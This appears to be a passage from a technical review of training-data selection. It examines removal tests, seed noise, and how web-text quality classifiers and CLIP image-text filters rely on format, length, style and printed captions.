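
A removal test checks a claim that certain examples matter for some behaviour. The tester removes those examples, retrains the model and checks whether the behaviour disappears. To rule out the effect of having less data, the tester also retrains after removing the same number of random examples. If the original examples share a surface feature, a further control should remove other examples with that feature. The test suits influence scores because they predict the effect of removal.

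Diddee and Ippolito included a form of removal test, a "strict random" baseline that drew examples at random after excluding everything any selector had chosen. It did worse than the other methods in most evaluations, so the selectors had found some useful examples, even though they seldom beat ordinary random draws consistently. The test does not show what made those examples useful. Excluding them also removed the longest answers from the pool, so length could account for some of the loss.

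The reverse test is to train a model on the lowest-scoring examples. When Engstrom and colleagues did this for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the model did worse than one trained on randomly chosen text. Many of the low-scoring examples contained questions and answers, so they looked relevant to the task. This is good evidence that the score measured the examples' effect on the model and not just their resemblance to the test.

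Nayak and colleagues tested the whole range of scores by dividing the candidates into ten groups by distance from the target examples and training a separate model on 500 candidates from each group. For a gradient-based score, the loss on the target examples rose steadily with distance. For RDS+ and a standard text-similarity score, loss correlated only weakly with distance, and for some tasks the most distant group gave the lowest loss, which makes these scores a poor basis for a cutoff.

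Removing the examples may have no effect even if they caused the behaviour, because others in the pool can produce it too. Fine-tuning data are often redundant enough for this to happen. In experiments by Pandia and colleagues, for instance, models trained on half of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it. Removing the whole group of similar examples makes a null result more informative.

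Removal may also weaken a behaviour without eliminating it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) measures this weakening in computation. It divides the computation an unfiltered model needs to match the filtered model's loss on the removed subject by the computation used to train the filtered model. A ratio of 0.01 would mean that the filtered model knows the subject only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1% of the computation. In the paper's experiments, filtered models improved more slowly on the removed subject than unfiltered models did as computation increased, so a test on small models alone could understate the effect.

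### Noise between training runs

Two models trained on the same data will differ because of the random seed, the number that determines choices such as the order of the examples. Gu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Data Selection Strategies on Language Model Performance*, compared DSIR with random selection using three seeds. DSIR led by 9.7 points on a grammar test, 28.4 to 18.7, but the standard deviations were 10.6 and 10.2. With n runs of each method, a 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly

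difference ± t·√((σ₁² + σ₂²)/n),

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations and t is 2.78 for three runs of each. The interval for the grammar test runs from −14 to 33 points, so the result is compatible with a large loss. On a test of logical inference, DSIR led by only 4.3 points, but the standard deviations were much smaller and the interval is 1.5 to 7.1.

Differences between selectors are often smaller than this. In *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored 35.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with random selection, 35.7% when training favoured examples with the highest loss, and 35.9% when it favoured those with the largest gradients. The standard deviations over four seeds were between 0.8 and 1.1 points. With a standard deviation of 1 point and four runs of each method, a difference must be at least about 2 points for a test at the 5% level to detect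 it 80% of the time. Detecting a difference of 0.3 points as reliably would take about 174 runs of each.

Each run of the random baseline needs a newly drawn subset as well as a new seed, because any one subset may be unusually good or bad. Testing five training sets with four seeds each requires training 20 models, so developers may want to use substitutes that need less compute, but some of these are unreliable. Diddee and Ippolito repeated their experiments with LoRA, which fine-tunes only a small set of added weights, and found that the results did not clearly correlate with those of full fine-tuning.

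### Retention rates and cost

A result at one retention rate may not hold at another. Ivison and colleagues selected 10,000 examples for each task, first from 200,000 and then from the full 5.8 million.

| Selector | Average score at 5% retention | Average score at 0.17% retention |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced random draw | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

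Stricter selection improved results for RDS+ but worsened them for the IFD and high-loss selectors, as expected if those two selectors' scores contain features that harm the model. The random baseline also fell, so the change of pool may explain about a point of the decline.

The best retention rate also depends on the training budget. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* estimates that its method should keep the top 3% of text for a training run of 10^20 arithmetic operations, but the top 30% for a run of 10^23. This is consistent with the advantage Mohri and colleagues found for unfiltered text in larger models. A selector that looks harmful in a large model might therefore have helped a small one, so developers should test at the scale and retention rate they plan to use.

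Comparing methods at equal training budgets shows which data are better, but not whether selection was worth its cost. Diddee and Ippolito estimated the cost of scoring Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 examples, at $12.66 for a language model's grades, $33.80 for DEITA and $111.15 for IFD. Fine-tuning on the entire dataset cost $15.60. In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, RDS+ was worth its extra computation only when it selected about 326,000 examples or more. A fair test of value gives the random baseline the computation that selection would use, for example by training on more data. Reusing scores across several training runs lowers their cost per run.

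### Evaluations that can expose a spurious proxy

All these comparisons can miss the harm if the evaluation contains few cases where the proxy and the target property conflict. Suppose selection raises accuracy by 2 points where they agree and lowers it by 10 where they conflict. If a fraction d of test cases conflict, average accuracy changes by 2 − 12d points. It therefore rises by 1.4 points on a benchmark with 5% conflicting cases, but falls by 1 point on one with 25%. For the formatting selector, the evaluation should include sound information in plain or untidy text and errors in well-formatted text, with separate results for each group.

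Nait Saada and colleagues found this kind of split when they divided a trusted collection into ten groups by their quality classifier's score. As filtering became stricter, the trained models got better at predicting the top-scoring group, but their loss on the lowest-scoring group rose sharply. The average over the whole collection hid the difference. They argue that the low-scoring documents resemble ordinary web text and so are probably worse. Human ratings could show whether that is true or whether the classifier is rejecting good documents for their style.

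An evaluation can also use the same benchmarks that the selector targets. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* selected text for its similarity to ten benchmarks, using only their training questions. A model trained on this text scored 66.5% on those benchmarks, compared with 64.8% for one trained on DCLM-Baseline. On 39 other benchmarks, it scored lower than the DCLM-Baseline model, at 44.2% compared with 46.3%. Removing test questions from the training data does not prevent this, because the model can still specialize in the benchmarks' subjects and style.

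The problem is worse if the evaluator has the same bias as the selector. In the example where formatting does harm, suppose the trained models learn the formatting of their data, and a judge adds 1.5 points for each standard deviation of formatting. The judge would give the biased selector 2.11, although its true usefulness is 0, and would give the version with formatting removed its true value of 1.75. Even the trivial selector would appear to beat a random draw by 1.32.

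IFD may share a surface preference with the AlpacaEval judge. In the large-scale comparison, it scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, against 43.2 for a balanced random draw, but only 17.0 on SQuAD, against 87.9. Ivison and colleagues attribute the high AlpacaEval score to the sources that IFD prefers, since training on text from GPT models tends to raise scores on that test. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) similarly reports IFD ahead of DEITA on AlpacaEval but behind it on difficult reasoning tasks. These results do not prove a shared surface preference, because the tests also measure different abilities. A more direct test would ask people to compare the same answers without knowing which model wrote them.

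Correcting the judge for one known bias helps only with that bias. Diddee and Ippolito compared a version of AlpacaEval that adjusts for answer length with IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions. The two tests ranked the fine-tuned models quite differently, and their scores were only weakly correlated when the selectors chose 1,000 examples. At 10,000 examples, the correlation was nearly negative.

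## Quality classifiers for web text

Several developers have released their quality classifiers, so outside researchers can run them on altered pages and train models on the pages they select. These experiments have found signs that several classifiers rely on format, style or length, even though they improve benchmark results.

### How developers build a quality classifier

Many quality classifiers start from a reference set of texts that the developers trust. The developers convert each text into features, which may be its words or an embedding, a list of numbers produced by a language model. They train a binary classifier to tell the reference texts from a random sample of web pages, then score every candidate page and keep those above a cutoff. Nobody labels the pages in the random sample as poor, so the negative examples include good pages too.

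The DCLM classifier, from *DataComp-LM* (2024), follows this design. Its reference set combines OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, with ELI5, a set of Reddit questions and their top-voted answers. The classifier is fastText, a simple linear model that takes little compute to run on trillions of words. Its features are single words and pairs of adjacent words, and the cutoff keeps the top 10% of pages. The developers warn that leaving some kinds of content in the training texts could make the classifier rely too heavily on "spurious" features instead of a page's main content.

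FineWeb-Edu's classifier learns from ratings instead. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, had the language model Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They told it to focus on school-level knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers. They then trained a linear regression to predict 410,000 of these ratings from embeddings, rounded its output to a whole number and kept pages that scored at least 3.

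On the other 50,000 pages, the classifier reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 82%. That figure measures agreement with Llama's ratings, so it would not reveal a shortcut that the ratings share. The filter kept 1.3 trillion of the pool's 15 trillion tokens. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on these tokens instead of unselected text from the same pool raised its accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a test of school science questions.

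### What an ideal classifier measures

A classifier trained on a reference set does not simply measure how much a page resembles that set. Let p_HQ(x) be the probability of document x in the reference set and p_LQ(x) its probability in the pool. If the training data contain equal numbers of examples from each, the expected loss from giving x the score s is proportional to

−p_HQ(x)·log s − p_LQ(x)·log(1 − s).

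The best score is the one at which the derivative is zero, where p_HQ(x)/s = p_LQ(x)/(1 − s). Solving for s gives

s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x)) = r(x) / (1 + r(x)), where r(x) = p_HQ(x)/p_LQ(x).

The score rises with the likelihood ratio r, so an ideal classifier ranks documents by r. Unequal numbers of examples from the two sets would change the scores but not the ranking. As Nait Saada and colleagues point out, a document can therefore score highly because it is common in the reference set or because it is rare in the pool.

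Suppose there are only four kinds of text.

| Kind of text | Share of reference set | Share of pool | Ratio r | Ideal score | Share of top 52% | Share of top 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 30% | 2% | 15 | 0.94 | 4% | 17% |
| Encyclopedia articles | 40% | 10% | 4 | 0.80 | 19% | 83% |
| News reports | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 0.43 | 77% | 0% |
| Junk | 0% | 48% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

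News reports are as common in the reference set as questions and answers, but they score less than half as high because they are very common in the pool. A strict cutoff removes all the news reports, even though they make up 30% of the reference set the developers chose.

Real classifiers may have a similar problem. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a fastText classifier trained on the same kinds of data as DCLM's appeared to systematically misclassify news articles as low quality. The suggested explanation is that news is common in web crawls but largely absent from OpenHermes and ELI5, which consist mostly of questions and answers.

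The ratio also explains why the choice of negative examples matters. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) replaced random web pages as negatives with pages that a first classifier had ranked between the 50th and 75th percentiles. These pages are typically fluent but not very useful, so fluency alone no longer separates the two classes. The change improved results for French and Spanish.

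This derivation does not cover classifiers trained on ratings. FineWeb-Edu's classifier estimates the average rating of pages with a given embedding, so its score does not depend directly on how common such pages are in the pool. Any shortcut it uses must come from the ratings, the embeddings or the way the regression combines them.

### Format words and length

A fastText classifier gives every word a fixed effect on the score and averages these effects over the page. *Predictive Data Selection* lists the words with the largest effects in DCLM's classifier. "Answer:", "Question:", "assistant." and "ELI5" were among the most positive, while "Posted", "Comments" and "2012" were among the most negative. Most of these words indicate a page's format and are weak evidence of whether it is accurate or well explained.

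The effect of "Answer:" is 620, and a 500-word page has about 1,000 features, counting word pairs. Adding "Answer:" once therefore raises the log-odds by roughly 0.6, ignoring the new word pairs it creates. This nearly doubles the classifier's odds that the page belongs with the reference texts. It is reliance on a surface feature by the definition in the first section, although one label would not lift most pages over the cutoff.

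The averaging can also make scores depend on page length. FastText adds the same end marker to every text, and this marker makes up a larger share of a short page's features than of a long one's. If the marker raises scores, it raises those of short pages more. *Predictive Data Selection* sets the marker's effect to zero in its classifier to avoid this problem. The marker could be one reason DCLM's classifier selects short pages, although its reference texts might also be shorter than typical web pages.

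Nait Saada and colleagues provide better evidence of reliance on length. They trained a classifier to tell RedPajama-V2, a large web dataset, from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers whose texts are shorter. The classifier favoured short pages. This preference remained when they changed which lengths of OpenOrca text they used, but disappeared when they matched the lengths of the web pages to those of OpenOrca. A classifier that used KnowledgePile as its reference set instead of OpenOrca did not favour short pages. The problem therefore depends on how the reference set differs from the web data, which a developer can check before training.

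DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's classifiers have opposite length biases. *Predictive Data Selection* used each one to select 10% of the same pool and trained 1-billion-parameter models on the selected data.

| Selection | Average length in characters | Accuracy on ARC-Easy (school science) | Accuracy on LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3,500 | 39.2% | 19.0% |
| DCLM | 2,500 | 45.2% | 22.2% |
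| FineWeb-Edu | 5,100 | 48.3% | 18.2% |

Both classifiers raised average accuracy on seven tests by about 3 points. A general advantage of short pages or of long pages cannot explain both gains. Either classifier could still be rejecting some good pages because of their length, and a control matched for length would help measure this effect.

The two classifiers also rate different sites highly. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the pages each classifier scored highly in one web crawl and found that only 368 of the top 1,000 domains were the same. The paper cites this disagreement as a reason to combine classifiers, since each finds good pages that the other misses.

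Turki and colleagues found that a classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic ranked French pages much like one trained on French, with a rank correlation of 0.88. These four languages share little vocabulary with French, so the Nordic classifier must have used something more general than French words. This could be quality or the formatting of the reference texts, which for both classifiers came from the same multilingual collections of questions, instructions and chats.

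A classifier trained on Spanish, Italian and other close relatives of French, but not on French itself, had a correlation of only 0.71, which makes the formatting explanation more plausible. Turki and colleagues suggest that patterns specific to those languages may have interfered. However, this classifier also used a broader reference set than the other two, so the lower correlation might be due to the reference set rather than the languages. Turki and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate semantic quality from shared formatting.

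### Whose language the filters prefer

Reference sets also differ from the rest of the web in who wrote them. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. The filter learned to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from a random sample of Common Crawl, with 91.7% accuracy. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools.

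In a regression on 10,000 student opinion articles that held other features constant, doubling an article's length was associated with a 9-percentage-point increase in the classifier's estimated probability that it was high quality. Articles about the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and sports articles scored 25 points higher. Articles with first- or second-person pronouns scored 5 points lower. The regression included no human ratings of quality, and longer student articles may well be better, so the association with length may not be spurious.

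Articles also scored higher if they came from larger schools, urban counties, or areas with more college graduates and more expensive homes, though each effect was small. According to the regression, a school would score about 7 points higher if its county were 50 percentage points more urban, its area had 30 percentage points more graduates, and local homes cost four times as much. Together, the school and area characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

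Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter with three independent standards of quality, since agreement with them would make its higher scores for wealthier areas easier to defend. The filter gave similar scores to articles from news sources with high and low ratings for factual accuracy. On 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The essay question mattered far more, with essays on whether advertisements exaggerate the quality of products scoring 67 points higher than those on the baseline question. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, the filter favoured non-fiction and novels over poetry and plays.

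The exam result is the most informative because it compares texts within a single kind of writing. The filter easily separated topics but barely separated strong essays from weak ones. Its developers may have wanted it only to remove spam and broken pages, and these tests don't measure how well it did that.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended the question to 10.3 million websites, using the pages where site owners describe themselves. They trained several classifiers with different reference sets and the same negative examples. Some acted like topic filters, so the classifiers removed text by people in different occupations at different rates.

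Hand-written rules had the same problem. A standard set of rules about length, repetition and symbols removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion but 19% from sites about law. Many of the fashion pages were product lists whose original content was probably mostly visual, so some of these removals may have been justified. Removal rates varied much less between world regions, from 26% to 31%.

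Penedo and colleagues found a related pattern in a model trained on FineWeb-Edu. It was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code than a model trained on the unselected pool, but generally worse on broad web text, Reddit and a collection of tweets in African American English. Much of this difference is intentional, since the dataset is meant to be educational. It would matter more to a developer who wanted a chatbot to understand informal writing.

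### Rewriting pages in Wikipedia style

The regressions on school newspapers show only correlations. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested reliance on style more directly by editing the text. They took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb, the pool behind FineWeb-Edu, and had the language model Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite each one as a Wikipedia-style article. They instructed it to keep every fact, add nothing and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with three classifiers.

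| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Rejected pages that pass at a cutoff of 3 after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract states that FineWeb-Edu's classifier would reverse its decision for about 7% of documents, but the body gives 6% for FineWeb-Edu and attributes the figure of over 7% to NemoCurator Mixtral, so 6% is the safer number. Either would be a large effect if it is a share of all pages, since the FineWeb-Edu filter normally keeps only about 9% of the pool's tokens. At a stricter cutoff of 4, rewriting still let about 1% of pages past FineWeb-Edu's classifier.

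The effect holds across subjects. In a second experiment with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sampled 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, and rewriting raised the average score in all of them. The agreement between the three classifiers is weaker evidence that the effect is general, because all three use the same embedding model, which could be the source of the effect.

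The main doubt is whether rewriting also improved the pages. FineWeb-Edu's grading prompt rewards clear writing, so a tidier page may deserve a higher score. That explanation is hard to accept for one published example, a customer's description of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it. Rewriting it in the third person, under the title "Preparation and Experience of a Notable Cup of Tea", raised its score from 0.52 to 2.76, which FineWeb-Edu rounds to 3, enough for the page to pass. The prompt reserves the third point for text that introduces key concepts from school curricula, and the rewritten version contains no more of those than the original.

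In other examples, rewriting did less harm. A blog post inviting readers to reply with a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79, which is still too low to pass. A page about a classroom exercise on binary code went from 4.17 to 4.15. The language model also added a closing sentence to that page recommending the resource to teachers, against its instructions. Additions like this could raise other pages' scores for reasons unrelated to formatting. The classifiers' embedding model also accepts only 512 tokens, so moving the main facts of a long page to the top may change which facts it processes.

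To find out where the high scores come from, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students rate 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's prompt, with three students for each page. The students' ratings averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, the language model that stood in for FineWeb-Edu's original rater. This suggests that part of the problem lies in the ratings the classifier learned from. The researchers chose pages whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting, so the 0.77-point gap may not hold for typical pages.

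The gap could also arise without the language model scoring pages higher for their style. If the model gave every page 0.77 points too many, the ranking would stay the same and a higher cutoff would solve the problem. Blind ratings of both versions, recommended in an earlier section, could distinguish uniform overscoring from a bias toward style. Without them, the experiment shows that rewriting can get some poor pages accepted, but not how many of the 6% were poor.

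### Better benchmark scores, worse fit to the reference set

To test how selection affects the trained model, Nait Saada and colleagues built classifiers from several reference sets, used each to filter RedPajama-V2 at a range of retention rates, and trained 350-million-parameter models on the results. Every training set was large enough to train on without repeating text. With most reference sets, accuracy on ARC-Easy rose as the filter became stricter. The exception was a collection of mathematical web pages, where very strict filtering lowered accuracy, probably because the selected text became too specialized.

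The models usually did not become better at predicting the reference set, as they should have if the filter worked by finding text like that set. As filtering became stricter, the loss on the reference set first fell and then rose. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

The example with four kinds of text shows how this can happen. A model that perfectly learned the distribution q of its training data would have an extra loss on the reference set of

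Σ p_HQ(x)·log(p_HQ(x)/q(x)).

The extra loss is 1.28 for the unfiltered pool. Keeping the top 52% removes the junk and lowers the extra loss to 0.63. Keeping the top 12% also removes the news, so the model assigns zero probability to 30% of the reference set and the extra loss becomes infinite. A real model would not assign exactly zero probability, so its loss would stay finite, but it would rise for the same reason.

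Nait Saada and colleagues compared classifier filtering with importance sampling, which draws documents so that the selection has the same mix as the reference set. With OpenOrca as the reference set, importance sampling gave a lower loss on OpenOrca than classifier filtering, but lower accuracy on the benchmark, ARC-Easy. When they used ARC-Easy itself as the reference set, importance sampling gave the better benchmark results. Matching a reference set closely therefore helps when that set is the target task, but may not help when it is only a collection that seems good.

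They also tested whether the classifier's score orders data by quality. Their criterion is that a cleaner dataset A should be so much easier to learn from than a dirtier dataset B that training on A is better even for predicting B. If θ_A and θ_B are models trained on equal amounts of each, and L(θ, B) is a model's loss on B, the criterion is

L(θ_A, B) ≤ L(θ_B, B).

The researchers first tried the test on data with a known order, which they made by shuffling the words in a varying share of documents. Datasets with fewer shuffled documents mostly passed the test against those with more, but datasets ordered by the OpenOrca classifier's score did not. The researchers also divided the pool into separate bands by score. Models trained on the middle bands did better on both the bottom 30% and the top 5% than models trained on those two bands.

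Failing this test is weaker evidence against the classifier than it may seem. Shuffled documents are damaged versions of normal ones, so clean text contains nearly everything a model could learn from them. Low-scoring web pages, however, are often a different kind of text, and even an excellent textbook would not teach a model to predict product listings. The result for the top 5% is stronger evidence, because a model trained on the supposedly best pages should predict those pages well. Nait Saada and colleagues suggest that the middle bands may be more varied. The failed test is one reason they think the score reflects style or subject more than quality.

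### Why filtering still helps

They attribute the benchmark gains to the classifier filtering the reference set as well as the pool. In the example, the strict cutoff discards news, even though news belongs to the reference set. This would help if, as they argue, the reference texts that resemble ordinary web pages are the worst ones. When the researchers fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the top-scoring tenth of KnowledgePile, its accuracy on ARC-Easy improved, but fine-tuning on all of KnowledgePile did not help.

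In another experiment, they selected the top 20% of the pool using OpenOrca, trained a second classifier with that selection as the new reference set, and kept the top 1%. A model trained on the final selection reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the new reference set. This mainly shows that a strict filter beat a loose one. It also seems to show that filtered text can be better than an unlimited supply of reference text, but the reference set here was itself filtered web text, not a carefully curated collection.

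Another explanation is that the classifiers favour text that resembles the benchmarks. DCLM's reference set consists of questions and answers, as do many tests of language models. Nait Saada and colleagues found that stricter filtering moved the selected text closer to common benchmarks in the embedding space. In the comparison above, FineWeb-Edu's classifier raised accuracy on school science by 9 points but slightly lowered it on LAMBADA, which does not test school knowledge. Penedo and colleagues chose their cutoff of 3 partly because it best balanced performance on knowledge tests and other tests.

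Some of the resemblance could come from test questions copied onto web pages. To study this, *Gaperon* (2025), which introduces a family of English and French language models, planted 35 benchmark documents among ordinary text and ranked everything with four quality classifiers. DCLM's classifier placed all the samples from MMLU and GSM8K, a test of arithmetic word problems, in the top 5%. A filter that kept only the top 5% would therefore make such questions about 20 times as common in the training data. The experiment did not measure how many leaked questions real pools contain, so it cannot show how much of the benchmark gain they explain.

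These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different results outside the benchmarks. The benefits of filtering should extend to most uses if they come from removing junk, but should shrink on tests that differ from the reference set if they come from favouring a benchmark's subjects and format.

### Larger models and unfiltered text

Removing junk also matters less if a model can learn from good text despite the junk around it. Mohri and colleagues, who found that unfiltered text eventually gave the best results, also trained models with added web documents whose words were in random order, in amounts up to eight times the size of the original sample. The shuffled documents hurt a model with 15 million parameters. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with them than without them, except at the largest amount, where it was still improving when training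 stopped. Shuffled documents still show which words occur together, and a larger model can apparently use that information.

Training on unfiltered text gave the lowest average loss over three collections, one of which was FineWeb-Edu, so filtering is not always best, even for training a model to predict educational text. However, the full DCLM pipeline, which includes the quality classifier, kept only 2.1% of the 670-million-token sample, or about 14 million tokens. Models had to repeat that text many times, and some of the pipeline's disadvantage must come from this repetition. Mohri and colleagues' estimate that unfiltered data could win at around 10^30 operations comes from a comparison with a set of simpler rules, not with a quality classifier.

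If the pattern holds at larger scales, relying on a spurious proxy does more harm as computing budgets grow. A small model benefits a lot when a classifier removes junk, which can outweigh the loss of good pages that it rejects for their style. A large model still loses those pages but benefits less from the removal of junk.

Mohri and colleagues expect false statements to be more harmful than noise, because a model that often reads that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn the wrong answer. They had a language model check web pages related to questions in four MMLU subjects, and more than ten times as many pages supported the correct answer as contradicted it. False pages may be rare, but a classifier that relies on style is poorly suited to removing them. For example, the GPT-3-style filter scored unreliable news sources as highly as reliable ones.

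## Image-text similarity filters and captions printed in images

Captioned images are easier to test than web pages, where rewriting the style can easily change the content too. A researcher can paint over the words in an image and leave most of the rest intact. Using such tests, researchers have found that CLIP, the usual tool for filtering captioned images, scores an image-caption pair higher when the caption is printed in the image.

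### How CLIP scores an image and a caption

CLIP's score for image i with caption t is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, f(i) from its image encoder and g(t) from its text encoder:

s(i, t) = f(i)·g(t) / (‖f(i)‖ ‖g(t)‖).

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders together on 400 million pairs from the internet. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, CLIP learned to match every image with its own caption. The probability it gives to caption j for image i is

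exp(κ·s(i, t_j)) / Σ_k exp(κ·s(i, t_k)),

where κ is a learned scale of at most 100. Training raises this probability for the true caption, and does the same for finding the right image for each caption.

CLIP's training objective does not require it to recognize what a picture shows. If an image of a book cover is captioned with the book's title, CLIP can pick the right caption out of the batch just by reading the title on the cover. Radford and colleagues report that CLIP learned to read some text during this training.

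Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) used image-text similarity scores to select the data for *LAION-5B*. They took images from Common Crawl and their alt-text, the description a web page supplies in case an image cannot load. They scored the pairs with ViT-B/32, one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models, and discarded English pairs below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26. This removed around 90% of some 50 billion images. The 2.32 billion English pairs that remained form LAION-2B, which became part of the training data for the image generator Stable Diffusion.

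### Painting over the words

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran text-recognition software on nearly 2 billion LAION-2B images and found printed text in 54.6% of them. In 33.4% of all the images, the text included at least one word of the caption. They call such captions parrot captions, and measure the overlap as the share of a caption's distinct words that appear in the image. An image of a bag that reads "Flute is my super power", captioned "Flute is my super power Tote Bag", has an overlap of 5/7, or 71%. The average across LAION-2B was 15.4%, or 30.5% when they counted near matches to allow for letters the software misread.

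In a smaller study called *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) sorted 500 LAION image-caption pairs by hand and found that about 40% had printed text in the image related to the caption. In roughly half of those, the text was the only thing in the image that matched the caption.

These counts show that printed captions are common, but not that CLIP relies on them. To test this, Lin and colleagues erased either all the printed text or only the words shared with the caption, using inpainting, which fills part of an image based on the surrounding pixels. Since any damage to an image might lower its score, they also erased areas where text appeared in other images. They scored every version with the CLIP model that LAION's developers had used.

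| Version of the image | Average CLIP score |
|---|---|
| Images without printed text | 0.322 |
| Images with printed text, unaltered | 0.336 |
| Caption words erased | 0.299 |
| Random areas erased (control for caption words) | 0.334 |
| All printed text erased | 0.297 |
| Random areas erased (control for all text) | 0.326 |

Erasing the caption's words lowered the average score by 0.037, while erasing random areas of similar size lowered it by only 0.002. The difference of 0.035 is large on CLIP's scale because, with κ at 100, it multiplies the odds of the true caption against a rival with an unchanged score by about 32. Erasing all the text lowered the score by only 0.029 more than its control did, perhaps because unrelated text such as a watermark can reduce the influence of the rest of the picture on the score. Some images did score higher without their text.

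The average score after erasure was still above 0.28, so many of these pairs could have passed the cutoff without the printed words, but the averages do not show how many needed the words to pass. The experiment covers only pairs that had already passed, including those that passed because of their text, so the average effect in the unfiltered pool could be smaller.

In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues printed single words on blank backgrounds and used each word as its own caption. The average similarity score was 0.317, with a standard deviation of 0.030, so most of these images would have passed LAION's cutoff despite containing only text.

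### Training models on printed captions

Lin and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on different subsets of LAION-2B, each with 3 million pairs, to find out how such pairs affect a model. The table gives their results for models with a ResNet-50 image encoder.

| Training subset | ImageNet accuracy | Average on 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.4% | 25.6% |
| No printed text | 22.8% | 28.2% |
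| Printed text in every image | 7.1% | 16.4% |
| Printed text, but no caption words | 19.3% | 24.7% |
| At least 30% of caption words printed | 3.1% | 13.7% |
| All caption words printed | 1.2% | 10.2% |

Printed text did little harm when it shared no words with the caption, so the overlap seems to matter much more than the text itself. But the subsets also differ in other ways that could account for part of the loss. Captions that appear in full in the image tend to be shorter, and images such as posters and book covers probably show fewer of the objects in ImageNet. Subsets of 12 million pairs gave the same pattern, with ImageNet accuracy of 36.0% for a random sample, 40.9% without printed text and 12.9% with text in every image.

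Image-text pairs with higher CLIP scores can be worse training data. Lin and colleagues erased the text in images and selected the pairs whose scores fell by at least 0.3. These pairs had an average score of 0.376 before erasure, but a model trained on them reached only 0.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Pairs whose scores rose after erasure had a lower average score before erasure, 0.319, and produced a model with 18.1% accuracy.

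### How much of the feedback loop is proven

The experiments establish two links in a feedback loop like the one described earlier for repeated selection. CLIP gives higher scores to images with printed captions, and new models trained on images with text become better at matching words to images of those words in print. The second link also appeared in CC12M, a dataset built with hand-written rules and no CLIP filter. ResNet-50 models trained on CC12M samples gave word-only images an average score of 0.121 when the training images had no text, 0.186 when they were a random sample, and 0.220 when they all had text.

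The claim that LAION's cutoff made printed captions more common is an inference. Testing it would require counting them before and after filtering, and Lin and colleagues profiled only the filtered data. They found that printed text was most dominant in the top 5% of LAION-2B by CLIP score. CC12M, which was built without a CLIP filter, had a lower average caption overlap (6.2%, compared with 15.4% in LAION-2B), but its other selection rules also differ from LAION's.

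The results for OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, are consistent with a feedback loop in which a model that favors images of text filters the training data for a new model, which then favors them more. OpenCLIP gave word-only images an average score of 0.368, compared with 0.317 from the OpenAI model that had filtered its data. However, a model trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered pairs from DataComp scored 0.338, so models can learn this preference from web data without a CLIP filter. OpenCLIP's larger training set may also explain some of the increase. A more direct test would draw two equally large training sets from one unfiltered pool, one at random and one by CLIP score, and compare the resulting models on word-only images. The next step of the loop, in which a model trained on LAION filters another dataset, is only a prediction in this work.

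### Mirrored images and masked text

Two fixes from 2023 also test whether a filter relies on text printed in images. In *The Devil is in the Details*, Yu, Tian and colleagues (2023) computed CLIP scores on horizontally flipped images. OpenAI cropped CLIP's training images at random but never mirrored them, so few of them contained reversed letters. Flipping an image therefore makes its text hard to read but leaves objects such as dogs recognizable. One image with the caption "Flow Seekers By Blue Derby Pods Ride" scored 0.478 unflipped and 0.144 flipped.

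The drop in a pair's score after its image is flipped horizontally estimates how much the score depends on legible text. Flipping needs no text-recognition software, but words such as "MOM" stay legible, captions that mention left or right may become false, and the method stops working if the scoring model was trained on mirrored images. Flipping a set of images without text would show how much the edit lowers scores for other reasons.

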